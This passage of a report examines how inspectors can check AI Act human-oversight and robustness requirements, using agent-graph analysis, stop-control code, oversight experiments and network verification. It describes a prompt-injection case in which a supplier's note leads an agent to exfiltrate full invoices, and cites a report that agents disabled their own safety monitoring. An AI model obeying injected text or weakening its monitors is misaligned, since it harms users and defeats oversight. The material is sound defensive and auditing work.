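An attacker could exploit one of the errors. To lock a file, a program gives the kernel a number that stands for the file. The kernel looked up the file and checked the permission, but then passed the number rather than the file to the locking function, which looked the file up again. Between the two lookups, another part of the program could make the number stand for a different file, and so lock a file without permission. The Linux developers fixed this in later versions.

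Approval steps can fail in the same way. Suppose a clerk approves payment 4711, and the program then fetches it from the database again before paying. If somebody has changed the amount in the meantime, the bank pays a sum that nobody approved. A tool that only looks for an approval before each payment would accept this program. CQUAL caught the Linux flaw because it labels the variable that holds the file, so the file from the second lookup counted as unchecked.

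*Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) describes tools the same team built to check the hooks while the kernel runs. These tools found some misplaced hooks, but only on paths that the test programs used. They would probably have missed the locking flaw, because ordinary programs don't swap files at that moment. They also supplied part of the specification by showing which permissions each operation needs. Deleting a file from a directory, for example, requires separate permissions to pass through the directory, change it and remove the file. With such a list, CQUAL can check that the right hooks come before an operation, rather than just any hook.

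The static analysis wasn't sound either. It ignored global variables, and it could wrongly treat an object taken from a larger data structure as checked.

### An approval step somewhere, or one on every path

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library in which they define the agent as a graph of steps and the permitted moves between them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that uses this graph to check agents without running them. The tool reads the graph from programs written with any of four frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK) and labels each step as, for example, a model call, a tool, a router that chooses the next step, or a human step.

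Agentproof has two checks for approvals. The existence check passes if the graph contains at least one human step. The optional path check passes only if every path from the start to a sensitive tool goes through a human step.

This graph, with seven nodes, could belong to a bank's loan agent. Each line gives a step and the steps that can follow it:

```
start         ->  assess
assess        ->  route
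route         ->  human_review, pay_out, send_refusal
human_review  ->  pay_out, send_refusal
pay_out       ->  end
send_refusal  ->  end
end
```

A language model assesses the loan application. The router sends large loans to a clerk, pays out small ones directly and rejects hopeless applications. The existence check passes because "human_review" is in the graph.

For the path check, somebody first has to name "pay_out" as a sensitive tool. Agentproof then removes all human steps from the graph and searches for everything that it can still reach from the start:

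| Round of the search | Steps reached |
|---|---|
| 1 | start |
| 2 | assess |
| 3 | route |
| 4 | pay_out, send_refusal |
| 5 | end |

The search reaches "pay_out" without passing through a person, so the path check fails. The tool can report the path as start, assess, route, pay_out. If the developer deletes "pay_out" from the router's line, the search no longer reaches it and the check passes. All of Agentproof's structural checks together take about a tenth of a second on a graph with 5,000 nodes.

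The failed check doesn't prove a breach of Article 14. The article requires that people can override the system's output, but it doesn't require them to approve every output. The bank may have decided that a clerk needn't approve small loans.

A passed path check establishes only that a human step comes before the payment. If the developer deletes "send_refusal" from the clerk's line, the agent pays regardless of the clerk's decision, and the check still passes. It also passes if "pay_out" can run again after a timeout, which would let one approval trigger two payments.

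An inspector could adapt the path check to Article 14(5), which requires two people to confirm a biometric match. She would remove each confirmation step in turn and check that the system can't act on the match without it. The graph wouldn't show whether the two confirmations come from different people.

The method works less well for agents whose model can call any tool at any time, because the graph of such an agent has an arrow from the model to every tool. If the approval step is inside the function that runs the tools, it doesn't appear in the graph, and the path check raises a false alarm.

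### Results on 18 workflows

Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they had written themselves, with 5 to 12 steps each. Ten had no human step. This doesn't show how common the fault is in real agents, because they deliberately included known mistakes, as they point out. They report no separate results for the path check.

The existence check has a reported precision of 75%, with one false alarm, which implies three clear faults. That figure excludes six other reports that were "arguable", meaning that a person might not be necessary in such a low-risk workflow. Precision would be 30% if all six were false alarms and 90% if all six were real. The graph can't be used to decide which are real, because it doesn't show how much harm a mistake would do.

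In LangGraph programs, Agentproof identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name. If the bank's developer renamed "human_review" to "clerk_review", the tool would classify it as a model call, and the loan agent would fail the existence check. A step called "humanise_letter", in which a model makes a refusal sound friendlier, would presumably count as a human step. Xavier and colleagues plan to look instead for the marker that makes LangGraph pause at a step. Developers could also label human steps explicitly, which would be the most reliable method if they all did it.

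### A sample rule that misses an unapproved deployment

Agentproof can also check rules about the order of events. One sample rule for agents that release software is "tool:deploy -> F tool:approve", where F means "eventually". Taken literally, this is a liveness property, which no finite run could violate, so Agentproof applies a stricter version that requires an approval after each deployment and before the next one.

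It does this with three states: idle, waiting and violated. A deployment changes the state from idle to waiting, and an approval changes it back. A second deployment during the waiting state is a violation. These are the results for five short runs:

| Run | Was each deployment approved first? | Final state | Violation reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| deploy | No | Waiting | No |
| deploy, approve | No | Idle | No |
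| approve, deploy | Yes | Waiting | No |
| deploy, deploy | No | Violated | Yes |
| approve, approve, deploy, deploy | Yes | Violated | Yes |

The rule misses a single unapproved deployment, and it wrongly flags two deployments that both had advance approval. Agentproof also supports a version with a deadline, such as "approve within five steps". That version would catch the missing approval if the run went on long enough, but only after the agent had released the software.

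The rule should be that no deployment happens without an earlier approval, which is a safety property. Agentproof's rule language can't express it directly because it has no way to refer to the past, and Xavier and colleagues leave this for future work. In ordinary code it takes a few lines:

```
approved = set()
for event, release in run:
    if event == "approve":
        approved.add(release)
    if event == "deploy":
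        if release not in approved:
            report(release)
        approved.discard(release)    # one approval covers one deployment
```

This version gives the right result for all five runs, as long as each approval names the release it is for. It also avoids the Linux mistake, because an approval for release 7 doesn't count for release 8.

The sample rule was one of 15 that Xavier and colleagues wrote to test their rule language. The language could express all 15, but they concede that they were unlikely to think of rules it couldn't express. An inspector who receives a provider's rules should try them on a few invented runs like these before relying on the results.

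Searching the graph did have one advantage over running the agent. In one workflow, the search found a path with no human review after the step that drafted an e-mail. Ten random runs of the workflow missed this path.

### Known flaws and live code

Agentproof's graphs are small and tidy, but a full-sized agent's checks are spread over thousands of files. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the code of OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands, read files and send messages on its user's computer. The paper's static tool, ClawAudit, uses rules to find places where the code fails to check a path, a web address or a caller's permission.

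OpenClaw's developers had published 602 security advisories in three and a half months, and the researchers could recover the faulty code for 446 of them. The researchers wrote the rules using the 229 advisories from before April 2026 and tested them once on the 217 later ones. The rules run on two widely used analysis tools. Semgrep compares code with patterns, and CodeQL queries a database of the program's structure.

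| Recall on the 217 later advisories | General-purpose rules | With ClawAudit's rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The improvement is large, and the rules did about as well on the later advisories as on the earlier ones, so they weren't just memorised examples. But the researchers counted a flaw as found if the tool reported anything in a file that the developers later changed to fix it, so a tool that reported something in every file would have scored 100%.

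The researchers then scanned all 16,433 files of OpenClaw's current code. Semgrep with the new rules produced 3,473 findings and CodeQL produced 3,756. One reviewer read 25 from each and judged 3 of each 25 to be real, a precision of 12%. With only 50 findings sampled, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 24%. A finding counted as real if the code matched the faulty pattern, whether or not an attacker could exploit it. The rules that produced the most findings had no real ones in the sample.

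Part of the difference comes from the base rate, since every file in the recall test was linked to a known flaw and most files in the live code are not. The rules also rely on names. One rule flags code that builds a file path from a variable with a name like "input" or "user" unless the same function contains a check with a name like "startsWith" or "isInside". Developers often put such checks in a separate helper function, and the rule then raises a false alarm. A tool that searched for payments without an approval in the same function would raise false alarms for the same reason.

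The scanner Agent Audit shows a similar gap. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026) report in *AGENT AUDIT* that the scanner found 40 of 42 flaws in a benchmark they had built, with 6 false alarms (87% precision). But in the later scan of OpenClaw, most of the raw findings seem to have been false alarms.

### Why missing intent leaves no trace in code

ClawAudit's recall varied with the kind of flaw. These figures cover all 446 advisories, including those from which the researchers derived the rules:

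| Flaw | Advisories | Semgrep with ClawAudit | CodeQL with ClawAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a link to a file outside the permitted folder | 15 | 87% | 87% |
| Bypassing a permission check | 77 | 58% | 81% |
| Letting a user name someone else's data | 10 | 50% | 60% |
| A list of forbidden items with an entry missing | 16 | 38% | 50% |

A program that follows a link without checking where it leads has a recognisable form, but a list with a missing entry looks like a complete one. Some of the hits in the last row may even be accidental, because any finding in the right file counted as a hit.

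Lists of actions that need approval have the same problem. A bank's agent might run its tools through this function:

```
NEEDS_APPROVAL = {"pay_out", "raise_limit"}
def use_tool(name, inputs):
    if name in NEEDS_APPROVAL and not clerk_agrees(name, inputs):
        return "refused"
    return TOOLS[name](**inputs)
```

Every tool call passes through the check, so the structure is sound. Suppose the agent also has a "refund" tool, and two banks use identical copies of the program. One bank's policy requires a clerk to approve refunds, and the other's doesn't. A static tool that analyzes only the code must give the same answer for both banks, so it is wrong about one of them. Better analysis of the code can't fix this, and a language model reading the code would also need the bank's policy.

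In the Linux study, too, the code did not show whether a missing check was a mistake. CQUAL reported that a program could keep reading a file it had loaded into its memory after losing permission to read it. The Linux developers replied that the check on each read was optional and not meant for such files, and they documented this.

ClawAudit suggests some ways to recover the intent. If nearly every function that opens a customer's account checks who is asking, the one that doesn't is suspicious. Past fixes and recordings of real runs can provide similar hints. But these are guesses, and a person has to confirm them. It would be simpler for the provider to list the actions that need approval, so that a tool can compare the list with the code. An inspector could then ask whether the list is adequate, which is a legal question.

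### What code shows about a stop control

The closest research on stopping concerns agents that don't stop by themselves. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for agents that can keep calling models or tools without limit. Most frameworks let developers cap the number of rounds, but a cap can be missing, switched off or attached to the wrong loop. For example, an agent may be limited to ten rounds per attempt while an outer loop repeats the attempt until another model accepts the result. As with approvals, the limit has to cover the path that repeats. Their tool, IAL-Scan, also doesn't count an exit as a limit if it depends on the model, as when a loop ends because the model stops requesting tools.

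IAL-Scan's static analysis flagged 340 loops that might lack a limit in 6,549 open-source agent projects. A language model then read the relevant code and rejected all but 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of these by hand. Filtering raised precision from 20% to 92% and, by their count, removed no real failure. Recall is unknown because nobody has a full list of such loops in these projects. The same kind of filter might remove many of ClawAudit's false alarms. It works well for loops because the code usually shows whether a loop has a limit, whereas whether an approval is missing may depend on a policy kept elsewhere.

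Stopping on a person's command is a different problem. In this program, the stop button sets a flag that the program checks before each application:

```
 1  stop = threading.Event()             # the stop button calls stop.set()
 2  def process(applications):
 3      for application in applications:
 4          if stop.is_set():
 5              return
 6          reserve_money(application)
 7          answer = ask_model(application)
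 8          if answer == "accept":
 9              pay_out(application)
10          else:
11              release_money(application)
```

If the clerk presses the stop button while the program is waiting for the model on line 7, the program still pays out on line 9. A search for a stop handler would miss this fault, because the program has a handler and its only loop checks the stop flag. If the model takes 10 seconds to answer and everything else takes a tenth of a second, about 99% of presses at random moments will come during that wait. A static tool can find the fault by looking for paths from the model's answer to the payment that don't check the flag.

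The repair is to check the flag again after line 7 and, if the clerk has pressed the button, release the money reserved on line 6 before returning. Without the release, the program would stop sooner but the money would stay reserved, which is hardly the "safe state" that Article 14(4)(e) requires. A static tool can check for the release only if somebody has specified that every reservation needs a payment or a release.

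### What only timed runs show

Code can show some reasons why a system might take too long to stop. Python's widely used "requests" library, for instance, waits indefinitely for a server's reply unless the programmer sets a time limit. A static tool can find every call without a limit, while a tester might press the stop button hundreds of times before a server failed to reply. But the code doesn't show how other companies' systems react to an interrupted request, or how long the delays actually are, which depends on the model, the network and the load.

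| What the inspector wants to know | From the code | From timed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the button is connected to a stop handler | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the program checks for a stop before every sensitive action | Yes, on every path in the code examined | Only on the paths that ran |
| How long halting takes | Only the time limits that programmers have set | Yes, for the load in the test |
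| What is left half done | Only with a rule for each kind of unfinished work | Yes, if the tester looks in every system involved |

To measure halting, a tester could run the loan agent under its normal load, press the stop button at random moments, and record when the last payment or other outside action took place. She would then check for money still reserved and transfers left unfinished. As with a random sample of log entries, 300 trials without a missed deadline would be good evidence of a failure rate below 1% under the same conditions. Testing the agent while it was idle would prove very little, because it would appear to halt immediately.

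She should take the times from the payment server rather than from the agent's screen. An agent that can run commands may have started other programs, which can keep running after the main one has stopped.

Hou and colleagues did not measure how agents respond to a stop command, and published figures on how long real agents take to halt are hard to find. A standard that set a deadline for halting would also need to specify how to measure the halting time. Even a fast, safe stop control is useful only if somebody presses it in time, which neither method tests.

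### Changes after the check

Some frameworks let a program change its own graph during a run, for example by adding another agent to a team. Agentproof's result no longer holds after such a change unless the tool checks the new graph. Xavier and colleagues recommend running the check automatically before every release, on a system that the workflow's developers can't alter. This covers changes to the code but not a deployer's later changes. For example, if a settings file holds the amount above which a clerk must approve a loan, a manager can raise it from 50,000 to 500,000, and hardly any loan will then need approval even though the graph is the same.

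An agent can also gain new abilities without any change to the bank's files. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services, and the company that runs the service can add or change tools. One Agent Audit rule reports when the tool configuration differs from a saved copy. An inspector could similarly store fingerprints of the code, settings and tool list, and compare them at the next visit. This wouldn't reveal a change to a model that another company runs.

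Agents can make such changes themselves. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents running on its models had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. The agent should therefore have no permission to change the approval function, its settings or the stop control. An inspector can't confirm this from the agent's code alone, because the permissions are usually set on the servers.

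## Checklists and human experiments on oversight

Program analysis can't show whether the person in charge will notice a problem and press the stop button, so an inspector has to examine the people as well. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two methods. An auditor can go through a checklist, which takes little effort but may not show whether the oversight works. Researchers can instead measure this by watching overseers deal with wrong output, but that takes time and expertise, and the result may not hold for another system or workplace.

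### What checklists miss

Langer and colleagues give sample checklist items taken almost directly from Article 14, such as whether the system has a stop button, whether the overseers have had adequate training, and whether anyone has made them aware that people tend to trust AI output too much. A bank could tick all of these even if its stop button doesn't prevent the next payment and the training was a ten-minute video. Auditors could add more items, for example on the skills overseers need or the maximum length of a shift, but it isn't obvious when the list would be complete. Langer and colleagues also warn that without testable standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

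Many companies will first encounter such a checklist as a free online tool. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, found 45 of these tools and examined 12. The table shows how many of the 12 address each of three articles of the Act in their questions or results.

| How the checker gathers information | Checkers | Article 12 (logs) | Article 14 (oversight) | Article 15 (robustness) |
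|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire that adapts to earlier answers | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed questionnaire | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Analysis of benchmark results or documentation | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 12 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Ten of the 12 checkers cover the rules on which systems are prohibited or high-risk, but seven, including the European Commission's own, leave out Article 14, on human oversight. Most can therefore help a bank find out that its loan system is high-risk, but not whether its oversight is adequate. Tao and colleagues saw no checker test users' answers for gaps or contradictions before giving a result, so a company that misunderstands a question gets a wrong result without any warning.

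The study doesn't calculate how often the checkers agree, but it gives examples of conflicting results. One questionnaire classifies any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, while another asks specifically about its use by law enforcement in public places. A shop that recognises faces at its entrance would therefore get different answers from the two. One chat assistant classified the same system as prohibited when the assistant ran on GPT-4o and as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, the classification changed from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected.

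### Human assessors

Unlike most online checkers, experts can ask follow-up questions. *Software Systems Compliance with the AI Act* (Scantamburlo, Falcarin and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that the University of St. Gallen held in July 2023, when the Act was still a draft. Twelve teams assessed four real AI applications from companies in sectors such as transport and telecommunications. For each application, they heard a 30-minute presentation and had about 15 minutes for an interview. Some companies also supplied short documents.

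Scantamburlo's team of lawyers, computer scientists and ethicists used a checklist and scored high-risk systems from 1 ("not initiated") to 5 ("completed") on each group of requirements, including human oversight. The scores measure a company's progress on compliance. Nobody on the team watched an overseer at work, so a company could score 5 on oversight even if its overseers miss most errors. Comparing the teams' reports would show how far expert assessors agree, but the paper covers only one team and gives few details of the applications because of confidentiality agreements.

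The more recent *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) reports some figures on agreement. It presents a tool that reads a system's documentation, but not its code, and uses a language model to draft requirements for that system. The study tests the tool on a program that ranks job applicants and one that analyses medical scans. All five AI ethics experts considered the hiring program high-risk. For the scan program, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one couldn't tell.

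The experts also rated 37 of the 250 drafted requirements, and a majority found all 37 correct and complete. However, they were comparing the drafts with the wording of the Act, and none of them opened the Python files that some drafts named. The tool could make checklists more specific with little effort, but someone still has to check whether the system meets the requirements.

### How often people catch wrong output

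*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the recent experiments, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants were good at spotting a mismatch between two numbers but poor at spotting a number that was the wrong one to use. They caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the definitions shown on the screen, such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company.

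Beck and colleagues also changed the task to see whether people would check better. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no difference either. Attitudes mattered more, since people who liked AI and automation accepted more of the wrong figures.

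Knowing the subject helps people correct an AI's errors, but they still leave many uncorrected. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 cases (39%). The rate was 17% for beginners and 57% for advanced programmers, though those groups had only six and seven people, respectively.

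One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily show the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the code beyond the compulsory test. This produced evidence of the error in only 35 cases, and in five of those the participants didn't understand what they saw.

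When participants missed the error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. An auditor will therefore learn little by asking overseers whether they feel able to catch mistakes.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed the hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when the previous task had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden error. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

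### What a better screen can do

A static tool can look for approval steps in an agent's code, but finding them doesn't show what the person sees before approving. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note make the agent copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file has an ordinary name.

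The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four screens:

| Screen | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
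| The same facts, with a sentence that states the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped. The benefit of the added sentence is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the last two screens could be anything from 20 points fewer wrong approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each screen.

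In a workplace where violations are rare, say 10 in 1,000 requests, people who behaved as they did with the last screen would stop about 8 violations but also refuse about 140 legitimate requests. Only about 5% of their refusals would be right. They would probably start approving almost everything, and the experiment can't show how many violations they would then catch.

Some other displays had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed small but important errors in a list of an agent's steps. According to Hossain and colleagues, a new display in that research helped people find errors faster but also increased their false confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a test on 122 questions where the AI model was unsure of its answer. Showing people the model's two most likely answers made them more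 accurate when the model was right, but not meaningfully more accurate when it was wrong.

AI advice can also turn right judgments into wrong ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports on medical experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right judgment with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make harmful switches more common.

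### Green's critique and the case for better design

In 2021 the policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people often can't provide the required oversight, and that the policies therefore give officials a false sense of security and an excuse for using flawed algorithms. Part of the evidence comes from a 2019 experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, in which people predicted how criminal defendants would behave before trial. According to the review *Man and machine* (2026), people who saw an algorithm's risk score did better than those who didn't, but significantly worse than the algorithm alone. The review also describes a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, but their error rates didn't differ significantly from those of judges without the tool.

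The main reply is that oversight fails when organisations design it badly, and that they can measure and improve it. In 2024, Sarah Sterz and colleagues, including Langer and Baum, set out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to change what the system does, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. Employers and developers can influence all four through the software, the choice and training of staff, and working conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, for example, training people on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and ensuring that overriding it doesn't harm their careers.

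The experiments support this reply up to a point. Hossain and colleagues showed people more evidence, which cut wrong approvals by more than a third. Programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how they had done, though practice may explain some of the gain. But even in the better results, a quarter to a half of the errors remained.

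Green and the defenders of oversight disagree less than it may seem. Green wanted agencies to provide evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and Langer and colleagues' experiments would produce it. The disagreement matters most when oversight fails a test. Defenders would redesign the oversight, whereas under Green's approach the agency would also ask whether to use the algorithm at all.

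### What a test at one bank would take

An inspector could plant 100 wrong recommendations among the files that a bank's clerks review. If the clerks caught 60, their estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, or more if some clerks were much better than others.

The number of files the clerks need to review depends on how rare the planted errors are. If half the files contain planted errors, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the clerks need to review only 200, which is four days' work for one clerk at 50 a day. But clerks who keep finding errors will look harder than usual. If 2% of the files contain planted errors, the test is more realistic but takes 5,000 files, or 100 working days. The bank also has to withdraw the planted decisions before they affect real applicants. A new model, screen or team could change the result, and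 Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests.

### Which method reaches which part of Article 14

The five points of Article 14(4) divide fairly clearly between the methods:

| What overseers must be able to do | Program analysis | Checklist | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | Whether the program displays errors and warnings | Whether overseers had training | Whether they notice when something goes wrong |
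| (b) Stay aware of overreliance | Nothing | Whether anybody told them about it | How often they accept wrong output |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Whether an explanation appears with the output | Whether the instructions cover it | Whether they draw the right conclusion |
| (d) Disregard or override the output | Whether an override exists and takes effect | Who has the authority | Whether they override wrong output and keep right output |
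| (e) Stop the system | Whether the button works, and how long halting takes | Who is on duty | Whether somebody presses it in time |

Program analysis takes the least work of any way to check the controls themselves under points (d) and (e). These controls give the overseer the power to change what the system does, which is the first of Sterz's conditions. An inspector should check them before testing any clerks, because a hundred days of work would be wasted if the override button were broken.

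Software can also do some of the detecting. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent used to make other files, much as taint analysis does, and compares each action with the user's instructions. It flagged 107 of 120 forbidden actions and raised 5 false alarms on 120 legitimate ones. The monitor did better than the volunteers did with any of the screens, though the test cases were different. When it blocked whatever it flagged or couldn't judge, the share of attacks that succeeded against one agent fell from 43% to 5%. The monitor needs a complete record of the agent's actions and clear instructions to compare them with. It caught 69 of the 80 violations that built up over several steps when the record was complete, but 51 when parts were missing.

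A low catch rate doesn't by itself prove a breach of Article 14, which doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch. If clerks miss 40 of 100 planted errors, the cause may be a confusing screen, which is the provider's responsibility, or too many files per day, which is the bank's. To find out, the inspector could repeat the test with a different screen or a lighter workload.

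## Proofs, tests and code checks for robustness

Even attentive overseers miss many wrong answers, so it matters how often the system gives them, which Article 15 of the AI Act addresses. Checking the code can show whether a system is prepared for faults around its model, such as a lost connection, but the consistency of the model's answers depends on its weights. For small networks, a program can sometimes prove that the answer stays the same across a range of inputs. Language models are far too large for such proofs, so the evidence about them comes from tests.

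### What Article 15 asks for

*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in the article. Those about behaviour are mostly in paragraph 4, on robustness, and paragraph 5, on cybersecurity. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret paragraph 4 as covering unintentional disruptions and paragraph 5 as covering deliberate ones. Machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" to mean resistance to attack. Evidence that a model withstands inputs crafted to fool it therefore applies mainly to paragraph 5. Nolte and colleagues also note that the Act doesn't define "consistent" performance, and that its duties apply to whole systems, whereas researchers usually test models.

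| What the article asks for | What code can show | What depends on weights or data |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent performance | Whether the versions of the model and software are fixed | How steady the answers are |
| Resilience to errors and faults | Input checks, time limits, fallback branches | What the model does with odd input that passes the checks |
| Backup or fail-safe plans | Whether a backup exists and when the program switches to it | How good the backup's answers are |
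| Control of feedback loops | Whether the system's output flows into its training data | Whether bias builds up |
| Resistance to attack | Who can change the training data and the model file | Whether crafted inputs mislead the model |

The middle column still needs a specification. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can assess robustness before deciding which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and against which disturbances. A video filter for children should above all let nothing harmful through, while a shop may accept false alarms from a system that detects shoplifters. Until detailed standards exist, each provider makes these choices for itself.

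### Faults that the code can handle

This function could fetch the score in the bank's loan program:

```
 1  def get_score(applicant):
 2      if not 0 <= applicant["income"] <= 10_000_000:
 3          return REFER_TO_PERSON
 4      try:
 5          return model.score(applicant, timeout=5)
 6      except TimeoutError:
 7          return 0.5
```

Because the bank's cutoff is 0.6, the program rejects everybody whenever the model is unreachable. A static tool would still find an input check on line 2, a time limit on line 5 and a fallback on line 7, which would earn three ticks on a checklist. A tester would notice the fault at once if she cut the connection to the model and submitted a good application. Returning "REFER_TO_PERSON" on line 7 would fix it.

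The input check is also weak. If a clerk enters a monthly income of 3,000 where the program expects a yearly one, line 2 accepts it, and the result depends on how the model handles it.

Feedback loops also show up in code. Suppose the bank retrains its model every month on its own loan records. Those records show repayment only for applicants the bank accepted, so if the model wrongly rejects people from one town, later records won't correct the error. Taint analysis could trace the program's decisions into the training data, but it couldn't show whether bias results. The paragraph on feedback loops covers systems that "continue to learn" after sale, and lawyers could dispute whether monthly retraining counts.

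Some practices are easy to find in code but prove little about robustness. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, links containers to the requirement of consistent performance. A container is a package that gives a program the same software environment on every machine, which removes one source of inconsistency. But a language model in a container can still give different answers to the same question, because such models usually choose their words partly at random.

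### Local robustness and interval bounds

Most proofs about neural networks concern local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an input x₀, within a radius ε, if

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for each input i

For an image classifier, x₀ could be one photo of a stop sign and ε a slight change in the brightness of each pixel. "Similar inputs get similar outputs" is a hyperproperty, but fixing x₀ simplifies it because a tool only has to compare the output for each nearby input with one known answer. There are still far too many nearby inputs to test one by one.

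Interval bounds deal with all of them together. The method replaces each input with a range and calculates the range of every neuron, layer by layer, until it reaches the output. Here is a network with two inputs, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

```
h1 = max(0, income + savings)
h2 = max(0, income - savings)
score = h1 - h2 - 0.25          # accept if the score is above 0
```

An applicant with an income of 0.6 and savings of 0.3 gets h1 = 0.9, h2 = 0.3 and a score of 0.35, so the network accepts. To find out whether small changes could alter that, the tool calculates these ranges:

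| | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Savings | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| h1 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| h2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Score, according to the bounds | 0.15 to 0.55 | −0.05 to 0.75 |
| Score, in fact | 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.15 to 0.55 |

The score's lower bound combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2. For ε = 0.05, it is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. This is above zero, so the tool has proved that the network accepts every applicant in that range.

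For ε = 0.1, the bounds include scores on both sides of zero, so they are too loose to show whether the network accepts everyone. The network still accepts everyone in this range, because h1 − h2 equals twice the savings here. The bound of −0.05 combines an income of 0.5, which makes h1 small, with an income of 0.7, which makes h2 large, but no applicant has both incomes. Interval bounds are a sound analysis, so false alarms like this one are expected.

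If the tool splits the range and treats incomes from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.6 to 0.7 separately, the lowest possible score is 0.05 in each half, which completes the proof. The best current tools use tighter bounds and choose where to split automatically. But every split turns one problem into two, so these tools often run out of time on large networks.

### What the best tools can decide

Researchers compare these tools every year in a competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,373 questions in the main track. Each question consists of a network, a range of inputs and a requirement for the output. The time limit per question was, for example, 20 seconds for a sentence classifier and 100 seconds for some image classifiers.

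The winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the questions, or 94%. It proved the requirement in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182, so a high share of decided questions doesn't mean the networks were robust. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

These are the winner's results on some of the networks:

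| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

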